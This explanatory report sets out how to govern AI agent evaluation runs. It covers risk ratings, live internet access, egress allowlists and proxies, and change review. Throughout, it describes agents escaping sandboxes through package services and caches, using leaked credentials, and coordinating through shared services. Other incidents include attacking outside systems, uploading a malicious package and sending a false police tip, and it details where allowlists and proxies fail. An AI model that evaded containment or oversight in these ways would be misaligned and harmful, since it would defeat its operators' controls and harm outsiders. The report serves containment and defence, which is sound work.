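| Capability | A released model with its usual protections | An unreleased model with its usual protections | A capable model with reduced safeguards |
| Copies | A few | Dozens, isolated from one another | Hundreds, or any number that can pass information to one another |

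A run rated low on every factor is exempt and can start at once, though the harness still logs it. If a run has one medium rating, its owner registers it, and it starts as soon as a program confirms that the run's settings match the registration. A run with two or more medium ratings, or a single high one, goes to a reviewer outside the team. A run with two or more high ratings goes to a senior group that includes security staff and at least one person from outside the organization.

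Averaging the ratings, though simpler, could let four harmless factors hide a dangerous one. High-rated risks also tend to make each other worse. For example, a model with reduced safeguards is much more worrying on the open internet than in a sealed container. The counting rule is still crude, because administrator rights over a company's main database would earn only one high rating, for authority. Some organizations would sensibly send any run with those rights to the senior group.

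Biosafety committees rely on researchers to describe their own experiments. For agent runs, a program could determine most of the ratings from the launch settings, using the network rules for reach, the credentials for authority, and the launch command for the number of copies. This would reduce the temptation to describe a run as safer than it is. People would still have to judge reversibility and capability.

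### Three runs through the scheme

| Run | Reach | Authority | Reversibility | Capability | Copies | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reading cached documentation | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Nobody (exempt) |
| 200 coding agents | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | A reviewer |
| Pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards and live internet | High | High | High | High | Medium | The senior group |

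The first example is an agent that answers programmers' questions from a cached copy of some software documentation. It uses a released model, has no credentials and writes only to its own sandbox. Its reach rating depends on what the cache does when a page is missing. If the cache returns an error, the run is exempt. If it fetches the page online, the cache is an indirect path to the internet, so reach rises to medium and the owner has to register the run. Such a cache can look like an internal service, as OpenAI's web cache and package mirror did.

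The 200 coding agents fix small bugs in a company's own software. They install packages through an internal mirror and open pull requests, proposed code changes that somebody must accept before they take effect. Each agent's credential lets it propose changes but not accept them, and the company can close a bad proposal, so authority and reversibility are both medium. The run is worth reviewing because there are so many copies. The reviewer should ask whether the agents share anything they can all write to, since OpenAI's agents got their message board through a shared credential for a package service. Capping the number of pull requests would also be wise, because 200 agents can easily open more than the company's staff can read carefully.

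One reviewer can approve the whole batch, and if the company repeats it every night with the same settings, it could become a pre-approved class. But a small change, such as having the agents open pull requests on other people's public projects, would send the run to the senior group. The proposals would reach strangers who never agreed to take part, and the company couldn't take them back once they had been read, so the risk rating for reversibility would rise to high.

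Forty copies of the pre-release model are taking a hacking test on the live internet, and they can't communicate inside the test environment. The authority rating should reflect what the model could plausibly acquire, so it shouldn't be low just because the model starts without credentials. Agents in the 2026 incidents found login details online and invented identities. The "medium" rating for copies may also be too low, because agents that can't communicate inside the environment can leave notes for each other on public websites, as AISI's did. The senior group can refuse the run, but it should first ask which of the conditions rated high the test needs.

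Under the scheme, the run that led to the false police tip would have rated high on reach, because it used random live webpages, and high on reversibility, because it could send a form to a stranger. The senior group would therefore have had to review a task about as routine as web browsing, which many organizations would find excessive. A technical block on submitting forms would have lowered the reversibility rating and left the run with one reviewer. This gives teams that want a faster launch a reason to remove abilities they don't need.

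The scheme would have done less for Anthropic's tests on Irregular's machines. The tests would have gone to the senior group because of the model's capability and the thousands of copies, but that group would have read the same mistaken statement that the environment had no internet access. Everyone involved believed the statement, so the senior group could not have corrected it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

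A sound laboratory contains a virus as well this month as last, and most of the danger comes from spills, needle injuries and broken equipment. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may look for a way out of its container, and a better model may find a gap that earlier ones missed. OpenAI's repairs to its package service held for only a day after evaluations resumed. Approval of an environment therefore has to name the model that reviewers considered, and running a new model there is more like introducing a new organism than making a minor amendment. NIH's draft would let a biosafety approval last up to three years, which is far too long for a decision like AISI's to allow open internet access.

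Some tools are harmless alone but dangerous together, and biology has a similar problem. NIH warns that a combination of genetic sequences can be riskier than any of the organisms they came from, and it tells researchers to assume at first that each sequence will work as it did in its original host. An approver could treat tools the same way. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to a website may each look safe, but an agent with both can publish the files.

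The number of runs is a more practical obstacle. At 30 full-committee decisions a year, Indiana's committee would need about 4,700 years to consider the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search one by one. Many of those runs presumably shared the same settings, so an approval should cover settings and a maximum number of launches. Even then, a program alone will have to approve the great majority of launches, and the people who set its thresholds will have more influence over safety than any committee member.

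Capability is the scheme's weakest column because AI has no settled hazard classes. NIH can list organisms by risk group because doctors have seen the diseases they cause and know whether treatments work. Nobody has a comparable list for models, and a model's name doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Even Mythos 5, which went out of scope most often in AISI's test, stayed within scope in most of its runs.

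Under the draft policy, an organism's absence from the lists for groups 2 to 4 doesn't place it in group 1, and if a new biological agent has no established containment level, the committee must wait for NIH to set one. An AI laboratory could be similarly cautious and rate every new model as high until tests support a lower rating. But the most informative tests are themselves dangerous runs, with reduced safeguards and sometimes live access. Sealed simulations are safer, but a model may behave well in one only because it has detected the simulation.

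## When is live internet access worth granting?

Until the summer of 2026, many testers routinely gave agents access to the open internet. AISI calls this common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models, along with switching off the developers' safety filters. Internet access was standard in AISI's own cyber tests, though Anthropic reported in October that it no longer is. The dispute since then has mostly been about whether high-risk runs, such as hacking tests of unreleased models, should have live internet access at all.

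### The case for access

Supporters of live internet access also have a safety argument. A hacking evaluation is supposed to estimate the worst that somebody could do with a model. Real attackers look things up and download tools, which is why AISI let its agents do the same. If a model fails a test only because it lacked a tool that anyone could download, its score is too low. OpenAI uses such scores to design safeguards before it releases a model, so a score that is too low could lead to safeguards that are too weak. That would put many more people at risk than a single test would.

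Agents also need the internet for ordinary work. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately turned on access in some tests to grade Claude on real-world tasks. It's hard to test whether an agent can find this week's train times without giving it access to a page that lists them.

Blocking access can also cause trouble. In May, the agent that first tried to get out through OpenAI's package service was only trying to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible.

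Five days later, according to OpenAI's report, another agent needed a protein database file. Unlike the first, it could browse the web through OpenAI's web cache. It searched for the file, failed to find it, and then tried a Hugging Face login token that somebody had left exposed online. The missing file seems to have been the problem in both cases, and giving the agents a local copy would have helped more than giving them internet access.

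### The case against

The people who bear the risk of a live run usually don't know it is happening. A company can accept a risk to its own systems, but it can't accept one on behalf of outsiders it never asked. After its test, AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. In Rijo's account of Anthropic's October disclosure, Claude broke into a university's server through a software flaw and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

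Most runs cause no trouble, but the five models with a clean record in AISI's test had only 44 runs between them. Even if all five share the same failure rate, 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 6.6% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 13 of every 200 runs would be bad. Testers would need roughly 3,000 clean runs in a row to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

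An approver also cannot assume that a model will recognize a real system and hold back. Anthropic found that its models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, partly because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Monitoring is the most promising answer to these worries, but live access makes it harder. In a sealed run, any outside contact is a sign that something has gone wrong, and Anthropic's live monitor for evaluations looks for such contact, among other things. Once the operator allows the connection, a monitor has to distinguish proper requests from improper ones, which can look similar. For example, downloading a tool from GitHub and researching one of its maintainers may both begin with a visit to the same page.

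The case against live access seems stronger for high-risk runs, at least where "access" means the open internet. AISI opened the connection so that agents could download tools, which doesn't require the ability to message strangers or open accounts. A tester who wants to know whether a model can manipulate a software maintainer could ask colleagues to play the maintainers, which would be less realistic but would involve only people who had agreed to it.

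### Three policies

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, and it is now building them for the ranges too. Its incident report doesn't explain what would count as a good enough justification.

Under OpenAI's rule, technical controls prevent high-risk or untrusted workloads from getting internet access, directly or through another service. These workloads can use only a cached access service, and only if a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can use the service through case-by-case exceptions, which can include live fetching, where the service retrieves a page from the internet on request. So the tests with the strongest case for realistic conditions can't have a live connection. OpenAI seems to have accepted somewhat less realistic results.

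On August 31, Anthropic turned off internet access by default for its own cyber evaluations and for those that partners run on pre-release models with reduced safeguards. If a partner's test of a pre-release model needed the internet, Anthropic said it would work with the partner to determine whether the partner could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. On October 9, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking, until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch the behavior it had just disclosed.

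The headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives the condition as being able to guarantee control of the agents. Anthropic's actual condition is weaker, because a reliable monitor can still miss things. According to Rijo, the company says the new tools blocked every case in its report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A harder test would use kinds of misbehavior that the monitor's builders hadn't seen.

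The October suspension covers only internal evaluations, while partners' cyber tests come under the August rules. Anthropic also has reinforcement learning environments with internet access, and its employees use Claude in their own work. In October, the company was still searching the records of both for similar behavior.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has since restored access. EconoTimes reported on December 5 that the company had revised its evaluation process after the visa applications and the false police tip, but the new process could keep the ban or replace it with conditions for going back online.

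Suppose a team is testing an unreleased model with its hacking filters off and wants the model to download one tool during the test. At AISI, the team could argue for a connection. At OpenAI, the tool would have to come through the cached service. At Anthropic, under the October terms, the team would have to wait for the monitoring or do without the connection.

For high-risk runs, OpenAI's rule is probably the best of the three because it doesn't rely on anyone judging a persuasive request correctly. Its weakness is that a team that wants live access has a reason to argue that its run isn't high-risk, so someone outside the team should decide. For all other runs, AISI's rule and Anthropic's condition work well together because they cover both whether the run needs the internet and whether anyone could stop it in time.

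### What can stand in for the live internet?

Cached pages are stored copies of real ones. When the agent requests a web address, it gets the copy, with the original wording and usually the original links. This is enough for reading documentation or old news, but it is less useful for anything that changes daily, and pages that weren't saved are unavailable. Searches, logins and forms generally don't work, which limits some tests but makes others safer.

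If a request form says "cache", the approver should check what that cache can do. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create files and small applications on Hugging Face's site, which would have been impossible if the cache had only served stored pages. The approver should ask whether the cache fetches pages it hasn't stored and whether it can send anything other than read requests.

A package mirror lets an agent install real software and see the same errors a programmer would. The agent loses the newest releases and more obscure packages. The safest version is a frozen, read-only copy with no outside connection. Building one is more work than it sounds because a package often depends on dozens of others, and someone has to make sure the copy includes them all.

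Simulated websites are the only one of these substitutes that lets an agent do something harmful without affecting an outsider. Engineers can build a working copy of a site, or have a second AI model make up the responses. Anthropic used the second approach in research it described in August. It had deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were all vulnerable to cheating, and wanted to see how far that model would go. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated third-party systems, so running the experiment on the live internet would have been irresponsible. None of Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree.

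A simulation is limited by its author's guesses about how the world would respond. A real maintainer might refuse a suspicious code change, ignore it or call the police, while a simulated one responds only in ways the engineers anticipated or the second model generates. The model under test may also detect that the site is simulated. A simulated site still needs a sealed network around it, because if the simulation breaks while the agent can reach the real internet, the agent may continue there, as Claude did with the visa applications.

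With recorded responses, the operator saves the replies from an earlier live session and plays them back when an agent makes the same request. Every model then gets the same replies, which makes comparisons fair. This works well for a narrow task, such as asking a weather service for tomorrow's forecast. It works badly for an agent that is free to explore, because its second or third request will probably have no recorded reply. The recordings can also contain passwords or personal data from the original session, so someone should remove these before using the recordings.

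All four substitutes can leave a task unsolvable if they lack something the agent needs. In its August guidance, Anthropic tells testers to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved, because agents that get stuck tend to look for another way. With a substitute, this means solving the task using only what the substitute provides.

### How much do the results change?

The realism argument for live access assumes that models do worse offline, which could be measured. Neither AISI's incident report, which makes the argument, nor Anthropic's August guidance gives a figure for how much worse. The obvious experiment is to run the same tasks with live access and with a substitute, then compare the scores.

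Measuring whether internet access improves a model's performance would take many runs. If a model solves 40% of tasks offline and 50% online, a tester needs about 385 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 43 of each, the number of runs Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, a tester could reliably detect only a gap of around 30 percentage points or more. Running each task both offline and online would reduce these numbers somewhat.

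A higher score with internet access wouldn't prove that the offline score understated the model's ability. A model that finds the answer sheet, as OpenAI's agents tried to do on Hugging Face, can score well without showing much hacking ability. Some of AISI's later runs had a similar problem because their results partly depended on what earlier agents had left on GitHub. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out why the score rose.

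Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run give some evidence on how a simulation affects a model's behavior, as opposed to its score. The model behaved much the same when given hints that the internet was real, but differently when told so outright. A simulated test can therefore show that a model is willing to do harm, but may overstate how often it would do so if it were certain the target was real.

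### What a written justification should contain

The table shows how a team might fill in a request for the forty-copy hacking test from the risk scheme. All the entries are invented.

| Question | Team's answer |
|---|---|
| What decision depends on the result? | Whether the planned cyber protections are strong enough for release |
| What went wrong with a substitute? | In 9 of 40 offline runs, the model needed a tool that the mirror lacked |
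| What is the least access that would fix this? | Downloads from two named software archives, with no accounts, uploads or forms |
| Who outside could be harmed, and how? | The archives' operators, if an agent attacks them or overloads them |
| What is out of scope? | Contacting people, using credentials found online, and any site other than the two archives |
| How do we know we'd catch a violation? | In a sealed rehearsal, the monitor stopped 48 of 50 planted violations |
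| When does the permission end? | After 40 runs or two weeks, or if the model or its settings change |

The request is careful, but a reviewer should probably refuse it because of the second answer. If nine runs failed for lack of certain tools in the mirror, the team can add those tools and rerun the test offline.

The request would be stronger if the test measured whether the model can find useful tools its testers haven't thought of, since a mirror stocked in advance would hold only the tools they had. The reviewer would then weigh the remaining risk, starting with the two violations the monitor missed. If both were slow downloads from the wrong archive, the team can fix the monitor and try again. If one was a message to a stranger, the run should stay offline until the network itself can block such messages. The next step is to turn the third answer into rules that a machine can enforce.

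## How does an egress allowlist work, and when does it fail?

A reviewer can approve a limit such as "downloads from two named software archives, with no accounts, uploads or forms", but to enforce it, somebody has to turn it into an egress allowlist and put a program between the agent and the internet to apply that list. The idea is older than AI agents. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue of security controls that tells organizations to deny both incoming and outgoing network traffic by default and permit it by exception.

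### How a request gets out

The operator first removes the sandbox's network connection. On Linux, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs each sandboxed command in a network namespace, a private set of network connections that is isolated here from the outside network. According to Anthropic's documentation for the local version, sandboxed commands have no direct route to the network. Removing the connection matters more than the list, because otherwise a program could ignore the list.

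The operator then lets traffic out only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't alter it. Claude Code puts the proxy's location in programs' settings. Most download tools read those settings, but many database drivers don't, so they fail even when their destination is on the allowlist. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* instead redirects all web traffic to a proxy in a separate container, which allows or blocks it and logs the decision.

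Software usually refers to a server by name, which a lookup turns into a numerical address. The proxy should do this lookup itself, because whoever controls a permitted name could point it at a machine inside the company. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that leads only to a local address, such as the one where cloud machines can request their own credentials. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also blocks names whose lookup fails or times out and, by default, names that lead to private networks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this a best-effort check, because the answer to a lookup can change before the connection opens. Closing that gap would require keeping the same address from the check through the whole connection.

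Next, the proxy compares the name with the list, but products interpret entries differently. In Codex, an entry for example.com covers only that exact name. In Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, the same entry also covers every subdomain, so copying a list from Codex to Copilot can widen access without anyone noticing. GitHub's documentation also describes entries that contain a path, which limit the agent to one folder of a site.

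The proxy can also limit the type of request. Web software uses a method called GET to fetch data and usually POST to send it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex's cloud version that permits only GET and two other methods meant for reading. To enforce such a rule, the proxy has to read the method, which encryption hides. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that Codex's local read-only mode disables one general-purpose type of connection entirely because the proxy can't check whether the traffic inside it is read-only.

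By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. It relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to misstate its destination. An organization that needs stronger rules has to run a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. Such a proxy can read everything that passes through it, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

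Claude Code protects credentials with a local counterpart to the vault and proxy in Anthropic's hosted service. A command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key on requests to hosts that the user has named. Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach and removes stored secrets before the agent starts. That protects the secrets well, but the agent can't use a service that requires one of them.

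Storing a secret can also widen network access. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session in Claude Code's cloud version can generally reach any host for which somebody has stored a secret, even if the session's network setting would otherwise block that host. An approver who reads only the list of allowed domains would miss this additional access.

### A policy for the 200 coding agents

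The 200 coding agents from the risk scheme install packages from an internal mirror and open pull requests on the code for their company's online shop. Their policy could be short, as in this example with invented names and limits.

| Destination | Requests allowed | Credential the proxy adds |
|---|---|---|
| packages.corp.example | Reading only | None |
| code.corp.example, only under /shop/ | Reading, uploading a branch (a separate copy of the code), opening a pull request | A token that can propose changes but not accept them |
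| Everything else | None | None |

The proxy looks up both hostnames itself and accepts only the address on record for each. It decrypts the traffic to check URL paths and HTTP methods, and it limits each agent to three pull requests. The harness runs outside the sandbox and contacts the model from there, so the policy doesn't need an entry for the model.

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug in how the shop displays dates and needs to open a pull request. Its command sends a request to the company's code site, code.corp.example, with a placeholder where the token should be. The only route out of the sandbox leads to the proxy, which finds the hostname on the allowlist and confirms the address. The proxy decrypts the request, which is a POST to the pull-request page under /shop/, the first from this agent. It replaces the placeholder with the real token, which the agent never holds, and forwards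 the request to the site, which receives an ordinary pull request. The proxy also logs the run, the destination and the decision.

The same agent then installs an image-resizing library. The package comes from the mirror, but its installation script tries to fetch an extra file from downloads.imagelib.example. The proxy finds no entry for that name, so it doesn't connect to the host. It returns error 403, the standard web code for "forbidden", along with the name of the blocked host.

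After a refusal, the agent can build the missing file from source, choose another library, or report that it is stuck. The error message should say that reporting is acceptable. If the log shows 140 agents hitting the same refusal overnight, the allowlist probably lacks something the task needs.

### What coding agents allow by default

The companies' own documentation shows how differently coding agents behave before anyone changes a setting.

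| Product | Network access by default | Ready-made list | Traffic the list doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Off unless the user approves a command | None | All command traffic, if the user turns on the network but not the proxy |
| Codex, cloud | Off once the agent starts | Optional, 71 domains | Setup scripts, which have full access |
| Claude Code, local | The user's own access, because the sandbox is off | None (the list starts empty when the sandbox is on) | The built-in web tools and separately connected tools |
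| Claude Code, cloud | Listed domains | On, with more than 120 entries | GitHub traffic, connected services, and hosts with a stored secret |
| Copilot cloud agent | Listed domains | On | Setup steps and separately connected tools |

Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes that block all outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows it. The "Balanced" policy allows traffic to the usual package managers, code sites and cloud services. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, the minimum setting still lets the agent copy code from GitHub and GitLab and propose changes there, according to Kiro's *Internet Access*.

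The last column matters most to an approver because an organization could write a careful allowlist for Copilot and then connect a tool whose traffic bypasses the firewall. GitHub warns that its firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

Claude Code's local version has two more defaults that suit supervised use better than an unattended batch. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it. And when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, where the allowlist doesn't apply. A person usually has to approve the retry, but it runs automatically if that kind of command already has standing permission. An administrator can turn off both behaviors and should do so for an overnight run.

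OpenAI's rules for its own staff are much tighter than its 71-domain preset. In a post dated May 8, OpenAI (2026) published a sample of the configuration it uses for Codex internally. The sample automatically allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks a site for sharing pasted text, requires approval for unfamiliar domains, and takes web pages only from OpenAI's cache. That same day, an agent in OpenAI's research environment first tried to reach the internet through the package service. The stricter Codex policy did not protect that environment because it had its own network rules.

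### What a permitted site lets an agent do

Ready-made allowlists include many sites where anyone can publish. Claude Code's cloud list contains GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text and every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. An agent with access to such sites can read instructions an attacker has posted there and may be able to send the company's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to allow such leaks.

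OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report on GitHub that contains a hidden instruction. An agent that follows the instruction sends part of the project's history to an outside server. An allowlist stops this if the server isn't listed, but if the attacker rents space under a permitted domain, the destination is permitted and the proxy lets the data through.

Rules about individual accounts or repositories work better than rules about whole sites. In the cloud version of Claude Code, GitHub traffic goes through a proxy that allows API requests only for repositories attached to the session and blocks branch deletion. But an agent can still read files from any public repository through another GitHub domain on the default allowlist, so the proxy limits what the agent can change more than what it can read.

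An agent can do harm even on a site with no hostile content. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. PyPI is on OpenAI's preset list, so that list alone wouldn't have blocked the upload, though it might have kept the model from getting the email account it needed to register. A rule permitting only read requests would have blocked the upload directly.

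Read-only rules block the easiest ways for an agent to do damage, such as uploads and most forms, but the agent can still leak small amounts of information in the web addresses it requests. OpenAI found agents in training leaving notes for one another in addresses that a shared page recorded. Some sites also change data in response to what should be a read request.

### The package service as an indirect path

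OpenAI gave its sandboxes an internal package service so that containers wouldn't contact public software registries themselves. It expected the service to reduce outside access and make downloads more reliable.

On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this service had its own internet access so that it could fetch packages, and agents got it to send requests on their behalf.

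The package service needed to reach only a few software registries, but agents could make it contact any address on the internet. A run can therefore reach whatever the services on its allowlist can contact for it, and whatever those contacts can reach in turn. If the package service had had its own allowlist, limited to the registries, the same flaw would have given the agents much less access.

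The shared credential made things worse, because a service can't easily tell runs apart when they all log in as the same user. After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed that credential from new runs and restricted the types of request agents could make. Within days, agents found another part of the service they could write to and were exchanging messages again.

On July 20, after it had linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped trying to repair the package service while runs were using it. It disabled 311 of the service's repositories that agents had used for messages and, at first, denied research runs any outgoing access. It later removed the service from the research environment. These steps interrupted a lot of research, but they didn't depend on finding every flaw.

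Outside services can also forward requests. Once online, OpenAI's agents relayed requests through another company's application and public tools that fetch web pages for users. For each internal or external entry on a list, the approver should find out whether it can contact other systems at the agent's request and whether one run can leave anything there for another. If nobody knows, the approver should assume both are possible.

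### How the laboratories rebuilt their networks

OpenAI's August plan puts two separate layers of network control around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster of machines that runs the sandboxes. Outgoing traffic may go only to approved destinations, and the company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still use. OpenAI says it intends that breaking into one run or one supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

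A list of permitted destinations is of little use if an agent can create a new connection for itself, so the plan also tries to stop runs and services from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI had a reason to include this because, on July 19, its agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points to its cloud systems, which may have exposed some internal machines to internet traffic.

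A second layer adds protection only if it fails independently of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 1% chance of containing a hole an agent can find. If the holes are unrelated, the chance that both layers have one is 1 in 10,000. But if both layers make an exception for the same package service, a single flaw in that service can let an agent through both, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. The third part of the plan, on supporting services, may therefore matter more than the second layer.

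Anthropic had made many of its changes before the incidents. In April, it began strengthening its defenses across the company, which included setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also retired shared internal services and required the remaining ones to verify each other's identity before communicating. Its August guidance for cyber evaluations permits one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, with the key for that service stored outside the sandbox.

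A default block makes mistakes easier to notice, because a forgotten setting causes a download to fail and an engineer complains. On an open network, everything seems to work despite the mistake, which is roughly what happened on Irregular's machines. In a review of its own recent evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The default block may have helped, though the company doesn't credit it specifically.

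The block covers only machines that Anthropic controls, so it could have done nothing about the incidents that Anthropic reported in July.

### Who should own the list?

The security or network team should own a run's allowlist, and the team launching the run should propose entries. The launching team shouldn't control the list because a blocked download delays its work immediately, while a leak may harm someone else months later. Each internal service on the list needs a named engineer who knows what the service can contact.

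Few products impose this arrangement by default. Copilot lets each project's administrators add entries unless the organization's owners forbid it. In Claude Code's local version, developers can add to the company's list unless an administrator locks it. In the cloud version, administrators can't impose one list on every member's environments, but they can offer a shared environment with an approved list. By contrast, OpenAI enforces requirements on its own staff's copies of Codex, and the staff can't override them.

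The agent must not be able to edit the list. Claude Code normally prevents sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, since a command that could rewrite them could expand its own access. An organization that keeps its proxy rules in the code its agents are working on needs to protect those rules in a similar way.

Each allowlist entry should expire on a set date. Another NIST control, reproduced in SPARTA's *SC-7(4)*, requires organizations to document the need for each exception and how long it will last. They must also review exceptions on a schedule and remove any that are no longer needed. Coding agents make it easy to keep entries indefinitely. When Claude Code asks about a new host, the user can allow it for the session or save the permission for future sessions. In the product's auto mode, where a second model reviews commands, an approval can expire as soon as a single command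 finishes. For a batch, it makes sense for entries to expire when the run's approval does, with an earlier date for anything unusual.

The best fix for the image library is to copy the missing file to the mirror, which needs no exception. If that would take a week, the owner could allow downloads.imagelib.example in the meantime, but only for read requests to one folder from the shop's 200 agents. The record of that exception would give the reason (140 failed installations), who requested and approved it, who else can publish on that site, and an end date seven days away. It should also include the blocked request. Copilot already adds similar details to the agent's pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

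The proxy should remove the entry automatically on the seventh day. If the agents still need the file, their team can request the entry again, and the owner can ask why the file still isn't on the mirror.

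## Does change review make runs safer?

Adding downloads.imagelib.example to an allowlist changes a system that was already working. Companies that run large software systems have long required approval for such changes, a practice known as change management, because a faulty change can take down a whole service. Research on this practice offers some evidence on whether approval would make agent runs safer, although most of it concerns failures that a company can undo.

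### How software teams approve changes

Many companies follow ITIL, a set of practices for managing computer services that distinguishes three kinds of change. A standard change, such as replacing a failed disk, is routine, low-risk and approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using, gets a faster decision from fewer people, who may complete the paperwork afterwards.

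Traditionally, a change advisory board reviews the more significant normal changes. Its members come from several departments and discuss what could go wrong, whether changes might conflict, and how to undo them. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that a large organization may make hundreds of changes a day, far more than a board that meets weekly can discuss.

Many software teams now rely more on peer review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code. They also add automated policy checks, which reject any change that breaks a written rule. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report from a Google research program on software delivery, gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it. In a gradual rollout, a team releases a new version to perhaps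 1% of users and watches for errors before releasing it to the rest. These methods work best with small changes, and O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* describes teams breaking big changes into small steps.

### Does approval from outside the team help?

DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people in 2019, most of them engineers or managers. It sorted them into low, medium, high and elite performers by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes.

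That number is weaker evidence against approval boards than it sounds, because two of the four measures concern the speed of delivery, and waiting for a board slows delivery down. For safety, the share of changes that fail matters more. DORA looked for evidence that formal approval lowers this share and found none. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals raise it, because teams release less often and put more into each release. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an earlier analysis of DORA's 2014 to 2017 surveys, in which outside approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the failure rate.

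DORA's results are compatible with having an approval procedure. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved and were confident of a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance. Each person answered it once, so the data don't show whether the board or the poor performance came first, and DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Large companies may also have both more boards and more complex software. DORA found respondents partly by asking people to pass the survey on, which favors organizations already interested in its methods. Only about 12% of respondents were low performers, so the 2.6 figure depends on the answers of roughly 120 people.

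Data from British finance is more favorable to governance, but not to boards. In 2021 the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, published a review of how firms had managed technology changes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes in 2019 led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency ones. These figures imply that major changes were about 8% of all changes but caused 19% of incidents, which is a good reason to review them more closely.

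Yet the boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that some had never rejected one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that boards might be acting more like flight controllers than inspectors. A board that has never rejected a change has given little evidence that it can recognize a bad one. Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, because teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting.

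According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the review also found that firms with longer-established governance had more successful changes, though this is again only a correlation. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that, in the consultancy's own research, effective change management was associated with more uptime, but sending every change to a board was not. All three bodies of evidence support some kind of change management, but none gives much support to having outsiders approve every change.

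### What happens when AI writes the changes?

AI has made the volume of changes to review a much worse problem. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, according to a passage quoted in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would take 625 people working eight-hour days. Anthropic's infrastructure changes go through automated review before they merge.

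*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on a survey with nearly 5,000 responses. Teams that used more AI delivered more changes but had less stable software. Of the ten outcomes DORA examined, only individual effectiveness was more strongly associated with AI use than instability was. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which reuses the 2025 data, argues that AI can produce code faster than manual review gates can handle. This is a plausible explanation for the instability, particularly because respondents also associated AI with better code, but the survey didn't test it directly.

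These results are better evidence about coding assistants than about agents. Jennifer Riggins, a technology writer whom Coelho interviewed, notes that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no 2026 survey to fill this gap.

*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes teams already under pressure from the amount of code awaiting review. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo bad releases, among other things, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This response fits DORA's advice to catch faults early and fix them fast.

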